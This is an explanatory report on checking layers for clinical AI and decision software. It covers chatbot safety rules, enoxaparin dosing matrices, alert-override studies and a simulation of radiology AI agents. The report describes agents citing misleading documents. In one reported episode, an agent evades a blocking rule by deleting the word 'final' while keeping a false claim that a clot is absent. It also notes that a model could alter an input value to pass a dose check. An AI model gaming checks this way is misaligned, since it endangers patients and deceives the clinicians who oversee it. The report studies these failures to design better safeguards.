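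1. If the user is in crisis or the conversation is about self-harm, the reply must contain a recognised crisis resource. For this check, only the US numbers 988 and 911 count.
2. If the user's condition is moderately severe or worse, the reply must suggest seeing a licensed professional.
3. The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
4. In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or approve of the behaviour.

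A fixed rule sets the severity in the first two checks. If any of four warning signs is present, such as a mention of lethal means, the severity is "crisis". Otherwise it is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for impairment in daily life.

The rules use sixteen facts, seven about the message and nine about the reply. The language model Llama-3.3-70B supplies fifteen by answering fixed questions, and ordinary code supplies the remaining one by searching the reply for "988" or "911". If the first check fails, the layer replaces the reply with a fallback message that contains crisis resources. It also replaces the reply if the third or fourth check fails. If only the second fails, it keeps the reply and adds a line recommending professional help.

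The team proved seven properties with Z3. Five concern severity, and one of these is that severity can't reach "crisis" without a warning sign. The other two define exactly when the first check applies, including an exception for disordered eating that one of the trainees wrote. The team also listed all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and confirmed that each leads to exactly one outcome and that every check can be triggered.

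Neither the proofs nor the list includes "unknown" as a value. If the model can't determine a fact, the code fills in the more cautious value. Unclear distress becomes high distress, an unclear warning sign counts as present, and an unclear context counts as self-harm. The enoxaparin matrix has rows for "unknown", so a solver can check what happens to missing inputs. In the chatbot layer, the substitution happens before the verified rules run, and none of the seven properties tests it.

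The default was also the researchers' choice rather than the trainees'. The researchers measured its drawbacks, then offered the trainees three options, with maximum caution applying if they didn't answer. The trainees agreed to keep the default. Lyu and colleagues say they have no evidence on whether it catches any crisis that the alternatives would miss.

### What the fail-closed default cost

The team measured unnecessary blocks using 500 prompts from a benchmark of health questions. These questions sound risky, but most of a panel of safety models had classified them as harmless. The team ran the layer before and after a revision that put the trainees' decisions into the rules and reworded the questions for the fact extractor. The share of blocked replies rose from 6.0% to 16.0%.

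The main cause was the new facts, not the new rules. When the team applied the new rules to the old facts, only one of the 500 outcomes changed. When they applied the old rules to the new facts, the layer blocked 74 replies. The revision had narrowed the definition of acute distress, and in 56 conversations the extractor now left that fact undetermined and gave its answers in the wrong format. Code repaired the format without changing the answers. The default then counted acute distress as present, which made all 56 conversations crises, so the layer blocked the replies.

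Only 56 other replies passed unchanged. The remaining 364 received the line recommending professional help, in 359 cases because the extractor hadn't determined the grade for distress or impairment. The team then recalculated the outcomes with two other defaults:

| Treatment of unknown facts | Released | Blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the dangerous value | 420 (56 unchanged) | 80 | 0 |
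| Assume the harmless value | 476 (471 unchanged) | 24 | 0 |
| Human review of every unknown | 56 | 13 | 431 |

Using human review as a compromise would send 86% of these conversations to a person, a workload that a crisis service might manage but a chatbot with a million users couldn't.

Many of the unknowns may come from the wording of the extraction prompt, which doesn't specify whether a message with no sign of distress should be graded "none" or "undetermined". If the model chose "undetermined" for people who hadn't mentioned any distress, adding one sentence to the prompt might remove most of the 359 added lines. The team hasn't tested this.

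The effect of the default also depends heavily on the conversations. In a second set of 294 conversations from a public dataset, assuming the harmless value would have changed only 2 outcomes, and the human-review option would have sent 42 conversations to reviewers. The layer blocked 22 of the 50 conversations the team had sampled as benign. At least 20 of those blocks must have come from facts that the extractor gave as definite, so a different default would not have prevented them.

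### Comparison with a language-model judge

The team also gave the full rules to the same Llama model and had it judge the 294 conversations directly. Its outcome matched the layer's in only 104 of them (35.4%).

| Measure | Checking layer | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| False crisis alarms | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
| Missing crisis resources overlooked | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Benign conversations blocked | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
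| Demanded a crisis resource that was already there | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Outcomes that varied between runs with random sampling | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Time per conversation | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The judge did better on false alarms, benign conversations and speed. Its strangest failure was marking 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis number as needing one added. When the same model answered the extractor's questions about these 55 replies, it identified the number in 54, so it could evidently find the number but didn't apply the rule correctly.

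This part of the comparison isn't quite even, because the layer had the text search result and the judge didn't. A developer could fix the fault by adding the search to the judge's system. Even after the team removed these false demands and made other adjustments, the two methods agreed on at most 41.5% of conversations.

The judge also flagged replies 106 times for giving a numeric target or approving of harmful behaviour. The first author checked 20 of these flags and found 19 wrong. The other was correct, and the layer had missed the problem. When the team let the judge explain its reasoning, the number of flags fell to 35, so a newer model that reasons before it answers may well make fewer of these mistakes.

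The layer's main advantage is that people can find out why it blocked a reply. The team could trace 56 of the 80 blocks to one reworded question, which would be much harder with a judge. Lyu and colleagues don't claim that the layer's decisions are safer, and they describe it as "not ready for deployment to users". The trainees often disagreed about how to label the messages, and the team settled 52 of 94 items by taking the more experienced trainee's answer. Other clinicians might also write different rules.

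### When caution doesn't protect the patient

A fail-closed default applies only if the software records an input as unknown. If the extractor reports "no crisis" for someone who is in crisis, the layer treats that as a fact. This error can easily happen when the layer reads one message at a time. "I've given my dog to my sister" may look harmless alone but alarming after a week of messages about hopelessness.

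Caution can also do harm. A person who describes self-harm may stop talking if they receive a standard message instead of an answer, and people who see the same referral line under most replies will probably learn to ignore it.

The easiest way for a developer to reduce blocks is to make the extractor always choose an answer, but this hides the problem. Some of the answers that replace unknowns are guesses, and the default no longer protects anyone from them. A drop in unknowns is an improvement only if the definite answers are still as accurate as before.

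The more inputs a matrix needs, the more patients will have at least one missing. If it needs ten inputs and each is independently missing in 5% of patients, about 40% of patients will lack at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A hospital that refers all these patients to its pharmacists will soon overwhelm them, so it needs a separate default for each missing input.

### Choosing a default for each input

If asking isn't possible, the choice between the dangerous and the normal value comes down to how likely each mistake is and how much harm it does. Let p be the chance that the missing value is really the dangerous one, M the harm from treating a dangerous value as normal, and C the harm from treating a normal value as dangerous. Assuming the dangerous value is better when

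p × M > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + M)

Suppose clinicians judge that doubling the enoxaparin dose is three times as harmful as halving it. It is then better to assume the dangerous value, a clearance below 30, whenever its probability is more than 1 in 4. A probability that high seems plausible for the 80-year-old woman but very unlikely for a healthy 50-year-old, so a single default for everyone would be wrong for one of them.

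The hospital can get a better estimate of p from patients whose result was missing at first and arrived later than from all of its patients, because results are not missing at random. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data via Missingness Fingerprints* notes that a laboratory value may be missing because nobody ordered the test or because the result was normal, and that the reason is rarely known. Doctors also tend to order more tests for sicker patients.

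For the enoxaparin matrix, reasonable defaults might be:

| Missing input | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Release one injection of 1 mg/kg, order the test, hold the next | The first injection is the same on both schedules |
| Weight | Weigh the patient | A high guess risks bleeding and a low one undertreats the clot |
| Active bleeding | Hold the dose and ask the nurse at the bedside | The answer takes a minute, and a mistake can kill |
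| Past reaction to heparin | Search the records and ask the patient, then refer if still unclear | Most notes don't mention it, so silence isn't enough |
| Reason for treatment | Refer to the prescriber | Treatment and prevention need different doses |

If a patient can't be weighed, the National Patient Safety Agency considers the patient's own figure more reliable than a staff member's estimate, but that figure can still be wrong. In one of the agency's examples, a patient who weighed 75 kg guessed 65 kg and received too small a dose.

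The creatinine row changes the matrix, because row 3 currently releases nothing. The hospital would have to approve the new action and verify the matrix again, including checking that no patient can get a second injection while the clearance is still unknown.

### Testing the defaults

A hospital can test its defaults for missing inputs on complete records from past patients. It deletes one input at a time, runs the matrix with each possible default and compares the resulting action with the action for the true value. For creatinine, the test would count doubled doses, halved doses and referrals, which clinicians can weigh against each other. Patients with complete records may differ from those without, so the hospital should repeat the test on patients whose missing result arrived later.

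The test set needs both dangerous and harmless cases. The 500 chatbot prompts were mostly harmless, so they could show how often the default interfered needlessly, but not whether it ever prevented harm. From those results alone, the best policy would seem to be assuming that every unknown is harmless.

The team should also run the test whenever someone rewords an extraction question, even if the rules stay the same. Lyu and colleagues found the cause of their extra blocks by testing both the old and new facts against both the old and new rules. The test uses saved answers, so the language model doesn't have to run again. A hospital that tested only its rules after such a revision would have found one changed outcome in 500 and missed the other 125.

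## Acting on a failed check and measuring the benefit

Once a check fails, the layer still has to do something with the output. For the 80-year-old woman, the model's proposal of 60 mg of enoxaparin every 12 hours breaks the rule for patients with a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min. The layer could respond in five ways:

| Response | What happens to the proposal | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | No order goes out | Her clot goes untreated if nobody notices |
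| Reduce to the limit | The layer releases 60 mg once a day instead | Nobody finds out why the proposal was wrong |
| Return to the model | The model writes a new proposal | The new one may pass and still be wrong |
| Warn | A doctor sees the problem but can go ahead | The doctor overrides the warning out of habit |
| Refer | A pharmacist or doctor decides | The decision comes late, or staff have too many cases |

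Simply rejecting an output that fails a check is enough only when nobody needs that output, as with unrequested dosing advice in a chat. The other responses to a failed check can look safer than they are.

### What a silent reduction can hide

Suppose the woman was admitted with pneumonia and no clot, so her record lists prevention as the reason for enoxaparin. With her kidney function, the matrix allows 30 mg once a day for that purpose. A scan then finds a clot in her leg. The model reads the scan report and correctly proposes 60 mg once a day, but nobody has updated the reason in her record, so the layer cuts the dose to 30 mg and releases it. She gets half the dose she needs, and the cut hides the discrepancy that could have revealed the outdated record.

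Reducing a dose can also hide a wrong input. If a note gives her weight as 132 without a unit, the model might propose 132 mg, and the layer would cut the dose to 60 mg using the correct weight of 60 kg from the database. The reduced dose is right, but the misleading note remains and may affect the next drug, which might have no weight-based limit.

Reducing a dose from 62 mg to 60 mg only corrects the rounding, but halving a dose means that the model and the rules are using different facts about the patient. A developer could let the layer make and record cuts of up to about 5%, and have it send larger ones to a person with both doses and the inputs behind them.

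### Revising until the rule is satisfied

Returning the proposal to the model takes no staff time, and if the model made a simple slip, naming the rule it broke may be enough. But this also shows the model what to change to pass the check. Suppose the model supplies the woman's creatinine as well as the dose. It can satisfy the rule by proposing one injection a day, or by reporting a creatinine of 1.4 instead of 1.5, which raises her calculated clearance to 30.4. The layer should therefore lock the inputs before the first check.

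Even with fixed inputs, each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50% of revisions are right, 10% are wrong but pass, and 40% fail the check again:

| Revisions allowed | Right answer released | Wrong answer released | Still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| 3 | 78% | 15.6% | 6.4% |
| No limit | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

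With no limit on revisions, one in six blocked cases ends with a wrong answer that no person has seen. For a drug like enoxaparin, one revision followed by a referral seems about right.

### Overrides in a neonatal intensive care unit

The benefit of a warning depends on how people respond to it, and infusion pumps record those responses well. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, analysed about 370,000 infusion starts from 2014 to 2016 in a newborn intensive care unit in Cincinnati.

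| Alert | Number | Overridden | Cancelled | Reprogrammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the soft maximum | 10,168 | 8,075 | 1,724 | 369 |
| Below the soft minimum | 5,358 | 3,500 | 1,741 | 117 |
| Above the hard maximum | 160 | 0 | 160 | 0 |

Staff overrode 79% of the alerts above the soft maximum. The other 2,093 led them to cancel or reprogram the infusion.

Many of the overrides were probably correct. The alerts clustered around a few babies who needed much higher doses than usual, most often at the end of life. In one month, a single patient's midazolam and hydromorphone infusions produced 827 alerts, about 75% of the unit's total. These alerts gave the nurses no new information and made useful alerts harder to notice.

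*Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* quotes van der Sijs's definition of alert fatigue, in which alerts take so much time and mental energy that people override the important ones along with the irrelevant ones. In the Cincinnati unit, staff overrode 71% of all alerts in 2014 and 76% in 2016, although the limits hadn't changed much. Melton and colleagues suggest that nurses may have become less sensitive to the alerts, but the change is too small to be sure.

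The pumps could not allow for an individual patient's needs. After a doctor confirms an unusually high dose and gives a reason, a checking layer could accept that dose for the same patient for 24 hours and warn again only if the dose rises further.

The hard limits stopped some very large errors, including one attempt at about 29 times the maximum. The team reviewed 20 of the 160 hard stops and judged 15 to be true discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have been running the pump fast to fill the tubing before connecting it. If those 20 were typical, between about 80 and 145 of the hard stops were real errors.

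*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger dataset, covering 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. On average, staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts about a large change in rate. Hard limits caused only a small share of all alerts, but 68% of those that led staff to change or stop the programmed infusion. The authors work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, and their data can't show which overrides were appropriate.

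It is harder to show that such limits reduce errors overall. Kuitunen and colleagues reviewed defences against intravenous errors and concluded that pumps with soft limits, alone or combined with hard limits, were unlikely to reduce these errors. In uncontrolled studies, between 4.8% and 14% of soft alerts led staff to avert an error. An earlier systematic review they cite was more favourable and listed a reduction in drug injuries among the benefits, but it also noted that staff override soft alerts and that pumps miss some errors.

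### Warnings when a doctor orders a drug

The enoxaparin adviser's warnings would appear earlier, when a doctor orders the drug. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs*, a review of software for patients with kidney impairment, describes a study by Chertow and colleagues of a system that suggested doses and intervals based on kidney function. Only 15% of its 97,151 alerts led to a changed order. Even so, 67% of orders had an appropriate dose with the system, compared with 54% without it, and 59% had an appropriate frequency, compared with 35%. The system helped most with frequency, which is the woman's error.

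So a warning that people usually ignore can still be useful. But about four in ten orders still had the wrong frequency. In a smaller emergency department study by Terrell and colleagues, 31 of 73 kidney alerts (42%) didn't lead to an appropriate dose reduction. Failure rates this high are a good argument for a hard block and a quick referral when an error doubles the dose of an anticoagulant.

Override rates vary so much that a hospital can't rely on a figure from elsewhere. The 2006 review cited in *Physicians' Perceptions* found rates between 49% and 96%. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports only 22% to 29% in a Saudi ordering system, where alerts about the maximum single dose were among the most common.

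Override rates also vary within one system. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings, ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. The published counts imply a rate of about 4% for other patients. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again, which is often but not always true.

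A doctor who overrides a warning may still have considered it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again. Software should record the reason for each override, because the count alone doesn't distinguish sensible decisions from careless ones.

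Fewer false warnings would probably help more than sterner wording. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead doctors to override warnings automatically and miss the ones that matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* cites evidence that repeating inappropriate alerts is associated with lower acceptance.

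### Testing warnings with simulated orders

Since 2009, many US hospitals have used a simulation run by the Leapfrog Group, a patient safety organisation, to test whether their record systems warn clinicians about dangerous drug orders. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. A hospital enters invented patients into its own record system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders drugs for them and records every warning. Most of the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was harmed or died. The test also includes harmless orders, and it disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on these.

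The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Hospitals did much better on basic checks, such as those for allergies, than on advanced ones, which depend on the patient's diagnosis, age or laboratory results. The rule that protects the woman with the clot is an advanced check. In 2018, hospitals scored 85.6% on the basic checks and 46.1% on the advanced ones.

In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) used the same test to separate the quality of a commercial set of drug rules from how hospitals install it. The product scored 94% with every alert switched on, but hospitals using it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24.2% to 100%.

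| Type of order | Product with every alert on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Wrong for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Potentially fatal | 100% | 81.2% |

The brand of record system explained almost none of the variation between hospitals. Hospitals' own choices about which alerts to use probably mattered much more. A hospital that buys a well-tested rules matrix could also weaken it by choosing poorly which alerts to use.

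But 94% isn't necessarily the right target. Switching every alert on would also produce many pointless warnings, so some hospitals may have had good reasons for turning alerts off. The comparison also left out orders that depend on laboratory results, so it didn't cover kidney rules. Two of the five authors work for the company that sells the product. More recent hospital scores average about 75%, but Co and colleagues note that systems still miss orders that need adjusting for poor kidney function.

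A high score also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on the warnings. If a system warns about 80% of dangerous orders and doctors override 30% of those warnings, it stops only 56% of the orders. Classen and colleagues cite a study in which each five-point increase in the score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. That is encouraging, but hospitals with higher scores may also have been more careful in other ways.

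### The Charité simulation

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), from the Charité hospital in Berlin, is the most direct recent test of rules around AI systems. The study tested six AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools, for example to open a report or save an entry. The agents recorded whether anyone had told the referring doctor about a finding, prepared the radiology section for a cancer conference, and updated the status of recommended follow-up scans.

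The team wrote 48 invented cases, and three radiologists agreed on the correct handling of each. For 43 of the cases, the team made a second version with a believable but misleading statement in an outside document. In one, a letter from another hospital placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side. That gave 91 variants. Each agent worked through all of them under three arrangements, which makes 6 × 91 × 3 = 1,638 episodes:

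1. Ordinary access permissions only.
2. Permissions plus 11 deterministic rules.
3. Permissions, the rules and a second language model as a checker.

The rules ran just before an agent saved or sent anything. They checked, for example, whether a cited report existed, was the current version and belonged to the right patient and examination. If an agent claimed that something had happened, such as a phone call to the referring doctor, the record had to document it. One rule rejected any claim about a status that had no test. When a rule blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice.

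A separate program with no language model then compared the saved entries with the radiologists' answers. It counted an error as high-severity if the error could immediately affect the patient's care, such as recording a blood clot in the lung as ruled out when it wasn't.

| Measure | Permissions only | With rules | With rules and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
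| The same, without misleading statements | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| The same, with misleading statements | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Blocked actions | None | 196 | 595 |
| Blocks that prevented an error | None | 71 (36%) | 191 (32%) |

The rules alone reduced high-severity errors by 2.8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranged from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 0.5, so they may have had no effect. A second statistical model of the same data did find a benefit, so a small real effect seems more likely than none. The evidence is stronger for the rules and checker together, which reduced these errors by 6.2 points (interval 3.0 to 9.5). Both reductions are exploratory averages across the six agents. All the cases were synthetic, so the error rates may be quite different with real records.

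The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, the error rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3, so the best agent without the rules did better than the average agent with every safeguard. A related Claude model helped draft the cases, which may have given Claude Sonnet 5.5 an advantage.

### The cost of unnecessary blocks

Between 64% and 68% of the blocked actions would have caused no violation. With the rules alone, 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks came from the rule that rejected untested status claims, mostly when an agent reported that it had finished. Writing tests for the common statuses might remove many of these blocks without weakening the other rules.

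The unnecessary blocks didn't measurably reduce the number of tasks that agents completed, because the agents could revise their work. In a hospital, though, each block would take time to resolve, and some would need a person. In one episode, four unnecessary blocks stopped the agent MiniMax M3 from saving its summary, yet the episode counted as free of high-severity errors. Evaluators should therefore report both errors and completed work.

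A better model can also make the rules look worse. Only 4 of the 35 times the rules blocked Claude Sonnet 5.5 prevented an error, compared with 11 of 15 for Gemma-4-31B, which made more errors. An agent that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for the rules to catch, but the false alarms continue. This doesn't explain every difference, since GPT-6.1-Sol also made fewer errors than Gemma, yet 8 of its 13 blocks were justified. Still, a hospital that upgrades its model should check whether the rules' warnings have become less reliable.

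### The errors the rules could not see

The rules could verify where a statement came from, but not whether it was true. A letter that names the wrong side for a collapsed lung can be genuine, current and about the right patient. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant episodes. They opened it just as often when they avoided a high-severity error as when they made one. They cited it as a source in 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in these episodes. So they usually found the misleading information and misjudged it.

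Omissions were also hard to catch, because a rule that examines each proposed entry can't detect one that the agent never proposes. Of the 502 high-severity violations, 275 (55%) arose when the agent reported that it had finished, for example without having sent a question that the case required. The language-model checker looked for omissions at this stage. A deterministic rule could also catch some, for example by keeping a case with an urgent finding open until the record shows that someone has told the referring doctor. For this to work, the software would need to record which findings are urgent.

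Revision caused further failures. A high-severity error remained at the end of 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block (24%). In one case, an automated alert suggested a clot in the patient's lung, and the hospital's scan report was still a draft. A scan done elsewhere two days earlier had shown no clot. The agent relied on the old scan, wrote that a clot was "definitely absent", and described this as a final report. A rule blocked the entry because nobody had released a final report. The agent deleted the word "final" but kept the claim that there was no clot, and the entry passed.

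The rule worked as written, but its message was about the report's status, so the agent corrected only that. A better response to a block like this would be to make the agent reread its sources before revising, or to have a person check the whole entry.

For two of the agents, the team replaced the Gemma checker with a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet blocked about half as many actions, but errors didn't fall further, and a similar share of the blocks were justified. With only two agents and one run each, this test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

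### A simple model of the remaining harm

The main reasons why a checking layer misses harm fit into one formula:

remaining harm = h × (1 − c × f × (1 − o))

Here h is the share of the model's outputs that would cause harm if someone acted on them, c is the share of these that the rules cover, f is the share of covered cases that have adequate inputs, and o is the share of the resulting alerts that people override.

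With illustrative values of h = 2%, c = 0.6, f = 0.9 and o = 0.3, 20 of every 1,000 outputs are harmful. The rules cover 12 of these, and the inputs are good enough to trigger an alert in about 10.8. People override 30% of those alerts, so the layer stops about 7.6 harmful outputs and misses 12.4. The rate of harmful outputs falls only from 2% to 1.24%, although none of the values looks especially bad.

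The formula also helps to decide what to improve first:

| Change | Remaining harm |
|---|---|
| None | 1.24% |
| Perfect inputs (f = 1) | 1.16% |
| No overrides (o = 0) | 0.92% |
| Rules cover every harmful output (c = 1) | 0.74% |
| A model with half as many harmful outputs (h = 1%) | 0.62% |

With these values, perfecting the inputs would help least, because they are already good in 90% of covered cases. If f were 0.5, as it might be for facts that appear only in notes, improving the inputs would help much more.

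In the Charité simulation, the agents couldn't override a block, so o was zero. The rules reduced high-severity errors by about 14%, and the rules and checker together reduced them by about 32%. These percentages roughly correspond to c × f, after allowing for revisions that failed. The illustrative value of 0.54 for c × f may therefore be optimistic for tasks that depend on judging documents, though it may be more realistic for checking doses.

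The formula assumes that stopping a harmful output prevents the harm. If a quarter of the stopped outputs came back in another harmful form, the remaining harm in the example would be 1.43% instead of 1.24%. Unnecessary blocks can also harm patients. If the layer blocked 5% of the 980 harmless outputs and one in 50 of the resulting delays harmed a patient, that would add about one case of harm per 1,000 outputs.

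### What an evaluator has to measure

To estimate h, clinicians have to review a random sample of the model's outputs, taken before the layer acts, without knowing which ones it would block. If they find 20 harmful outputs in 1,000, the true rate could be between about 1.2% and 3.1%. Counting blocks cannot replace this review, because most blocks may be unnecessary and the harmful outputs that pass leave no record.

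To estimate c, the evaluator takes each harmful output, enters the correct facts by hand and checks whether the rules block it. If the rules block 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the true coverage could be as low as 36% or as high as 81%. Planting more errors would make the estimate more precise, but people tend to plant errors they have already thought of, which the rules probably cover best.

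To measure f, the evaluator reruns the covered cases with the inputs that the software extracted. If the rules block 12 cases with the correct facts but only 9 with the extracted ones, f is 0.75. The difference comes from the inputs, including facts that the software recorded as definite but got wrong.

The value of o has to be estimated from harmful outputs only. In the neonatal unit, staff overrode 79% of alerts for doses above the soft maximum, but many of those doses were right for the baby, so using 0.79 for o would probably make the layer look worse than it is. An evaluator needs to review the overridden alerts and count the doses that were dangerous. The count should include orders that staff re-entered by another route, such as a pump's basic mode. For a hard limit, o is zero only if no such route exists.

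A trial comparing patients with and without the layer would measure the benefit more directly, but it would have to be large because harm is rare. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 2% to 1.24% with 80% power takes more than 4,000 outputs in each group. A hospital is more likely to manage the separate measurements. It should make each one for fatal harms and again for minor harms, because a layer that stops every tenfold overdose but misses most rashes is much better than one that does the reverse, even if both prevent the same number of harms.

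## Maintaining the rules and documenting them for regulators

The checking layer can become less safe after its evaluation even if nobody edits the rules matrix, because it relies on drug labels, laboratory results, codes and a language model that other people can change.

### How an alert stopped without an edit

Amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, can damage the thyroid gland. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert that reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking it. The alert stopped working after someone changed the drug's code in another system, because the unchanged rule still searched for the old code. The software gave no warning because finding no match isn't an error.

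Doctors often miss thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* followed 1,306 patients who had started long-term amiodarone. Guidelines recommend a thyroid test before treatment and every six months afterwards, but 17.3% of the patients had no recorded test in 18 months. About a quarter of those tested developed an underactive or overactive thyroid, though doctors may have tested people with symptoms more often, which would inflate this figure.

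A proof would not have prevented the failure, because the rule still worked correctly for the old code.

Lists of codes can also be wrong from the start. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. Some caused false alerts and others stopped necessary ones. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug doesn't reach the rest of the body. For example, a rule against giving two anticoagulants might treat a heparin gel for bruises like an injection. These lists therefore need the same change control as the rules.

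The enoxaparin matrix could fail in similar ways. The changes in this table are invented:

| What changes | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A new label reduces the dose below a clearance of 35, not 30 | Patients between 30 and 35 get too much | Comparing the two labels |
| The laboratory reports creatinine in µmol/L instead of mg/dL | The range check rejects every result, so every patient goes to a person | A jump in referrals |
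| A new creatinine test gives results 7% lower | The 80-year-old woman's 1.5 becomes 1.4, and she gets two injections a day | A notice from the laboratory, or a shift in average results |
| The hospital adopts a new code for heparin-induced thrombocytopenia | The software records no contraindication | A fall in the number of patients with that contraindication |
| A new model answers "no" instead of "unknown" when a note doesn't mention bleeding | The matrix releases a dose instead of asking a person | Running both models on the same notes |

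The new unit is the least dangerous because the software rejects the results. In the other cases, it releases doses that look normal.

A supplier that hosts a model may replace it without telling the hospital, so the hospital should require a fixed model version in its contract. It should also treat a new version or a new prompt like an edit to the rules, because even rewording a question changed the extracted facts in the chatbot study by Lyu and colleagues.

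### Changing the rules safely

Every matrix needs a named owner, usually a pharmacist or doctor, who can approve changes to it and switch it off. The owner also needs to know who controls each input. If the laboratory manager doesn't know the matrix exists, nobody will think to warn its owner about a new creatinine test.

| Step | What it needs | Example of a fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Name an owner | A person with authority | Nobody has read the new label |
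| Edit the rules and properties | The label or guideline | The new rule leaves out "in hospital" |
| Re-run the proof | A solver | Two rows match the same patient |
| Compare the old and new tables | A solver | The edit also changed another group's dose |
| Replay past cases | Patient data | Referrals would triple |
| Test the extractor | Patient notes and correct answers | The new model misses nosebleeds |
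| Release in stages | Live patient data | The new code doesn't match current records |
| Monitor the rules | Live patient data | A rule has stopped firing |

Suppose the label change in the invented example, from 30 to 35, is real. The old property, that nobody with a clearance below 30 gets a twice-daily dose, still holds for the old table, so re-running the proof would give false reassurance. The owner should first change the threshold in the property to 35 and check the old table against it. The solver should find a counterexample, such as a patient with a clearance of 32. If it doesn't, the new property or its encoding is wrong.

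The programmer then edits the table. If they change row 4 to "below 35" but leave row 5 at "30 or above", the solver finds that both rows match the patient with a clearance of 32. Once they have fixed this, the solver can compare the two versions. If the new label changes only the treatment dose, the programmer asks for an input that satisfies:

old action ≠ new action, and not (contraindication = no and indication = treatment and 30 ≤ clearance < 35)

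If no such input exists, the edit changed nothing outside the intended group. This check is useful for large tables, where people can easily overlook side effects.

A similar comparison helps with urgent changes. If a safety warning adds a contraindication, the solver can check that the new table never allows a dose that the old one blocked or referred. The hospital could then release the change the same day and finish the other tests later. The hospital would still need a plan for patients whose doses the new table now blocks.

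### What needs patient data

The solver can show that patients with a clearance of 32 will get a different dose, but not how many such patients there are. To find out, the hospital runs both versions of the rules on inputs from past patients. A pharmacist then reviews the actions that changed.

Replaying old cases can miss a renamed code, because old records contain the old code. A replay of last year's amiodarone patients would have triggered every alert correctly. The test should therefore include cases from the live system from the past few days.

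Replaying saved inputs doesn't test the fact extractor either. To test it, the hospital can run the old and new models on the same 1,000 notes. If the models disagree on 30, clinicians read those 30 and decide which answers are right. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the other notes, because both models may have made the same mistake. The hospital should report accuracy separately for each input, since a model that reads weights perfectly but misses one bleed in ten can still have a high average.

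The software can then run the new version silently, recording its verdicts while the old version still controls the orders. If the new version mishandles one case in 200, about 600 silent cases give a 95% chance of including at least one mishandled case (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰), though somebody still has to recognise the mistake. A silent test can't show how staff respond to warnings, so the new version should next go live on one ward, then in the rest of the hospital.

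The system should record the version numbers of the rules, code lists, prompt and model with each decision. If a fault appears later, the hospital can find the patients it affected. This matters because restoring the old version stops new errors but doesn't correct the dose for patients already taking the wrong one.

### Watching for rules that go quiet

A rule that suddenly fires much more often usually attracts attention because staff complain. A rule that stops may go unnoticed for years. If it normally fires m times in a period, and the cases are independent, the chance that it doesn't fire at all is

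e⁻ᵐ

A rule that fires five times a week on average has only a 0.7% chance of not firing in a given week, so somebody should investigate if that happens. A rule that fires once a month on average still has about a 5% chance of not firing for three months.

A gradual decline is harder to notice. Suppose an alert fires 20 times a week, and each week 3% of the remaining patients switch to a renamed code as doctors renew their prescriptions. After ten weeks, the expected number of alerts is about 15 a week, which could be ordinary variation. After a year it is about 4. Comparing each week with the one before would probably never raise an alarm, so the software should also compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

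For rules that are rarely triggered, the hospital can send a fictional patient through the system every night and check that the layer blocks the dose. But if the patient's record contains the drug's old code, the test will keep passing after the code changes. The test should therefore enter a new order each night through the ordering screen that doctors use.

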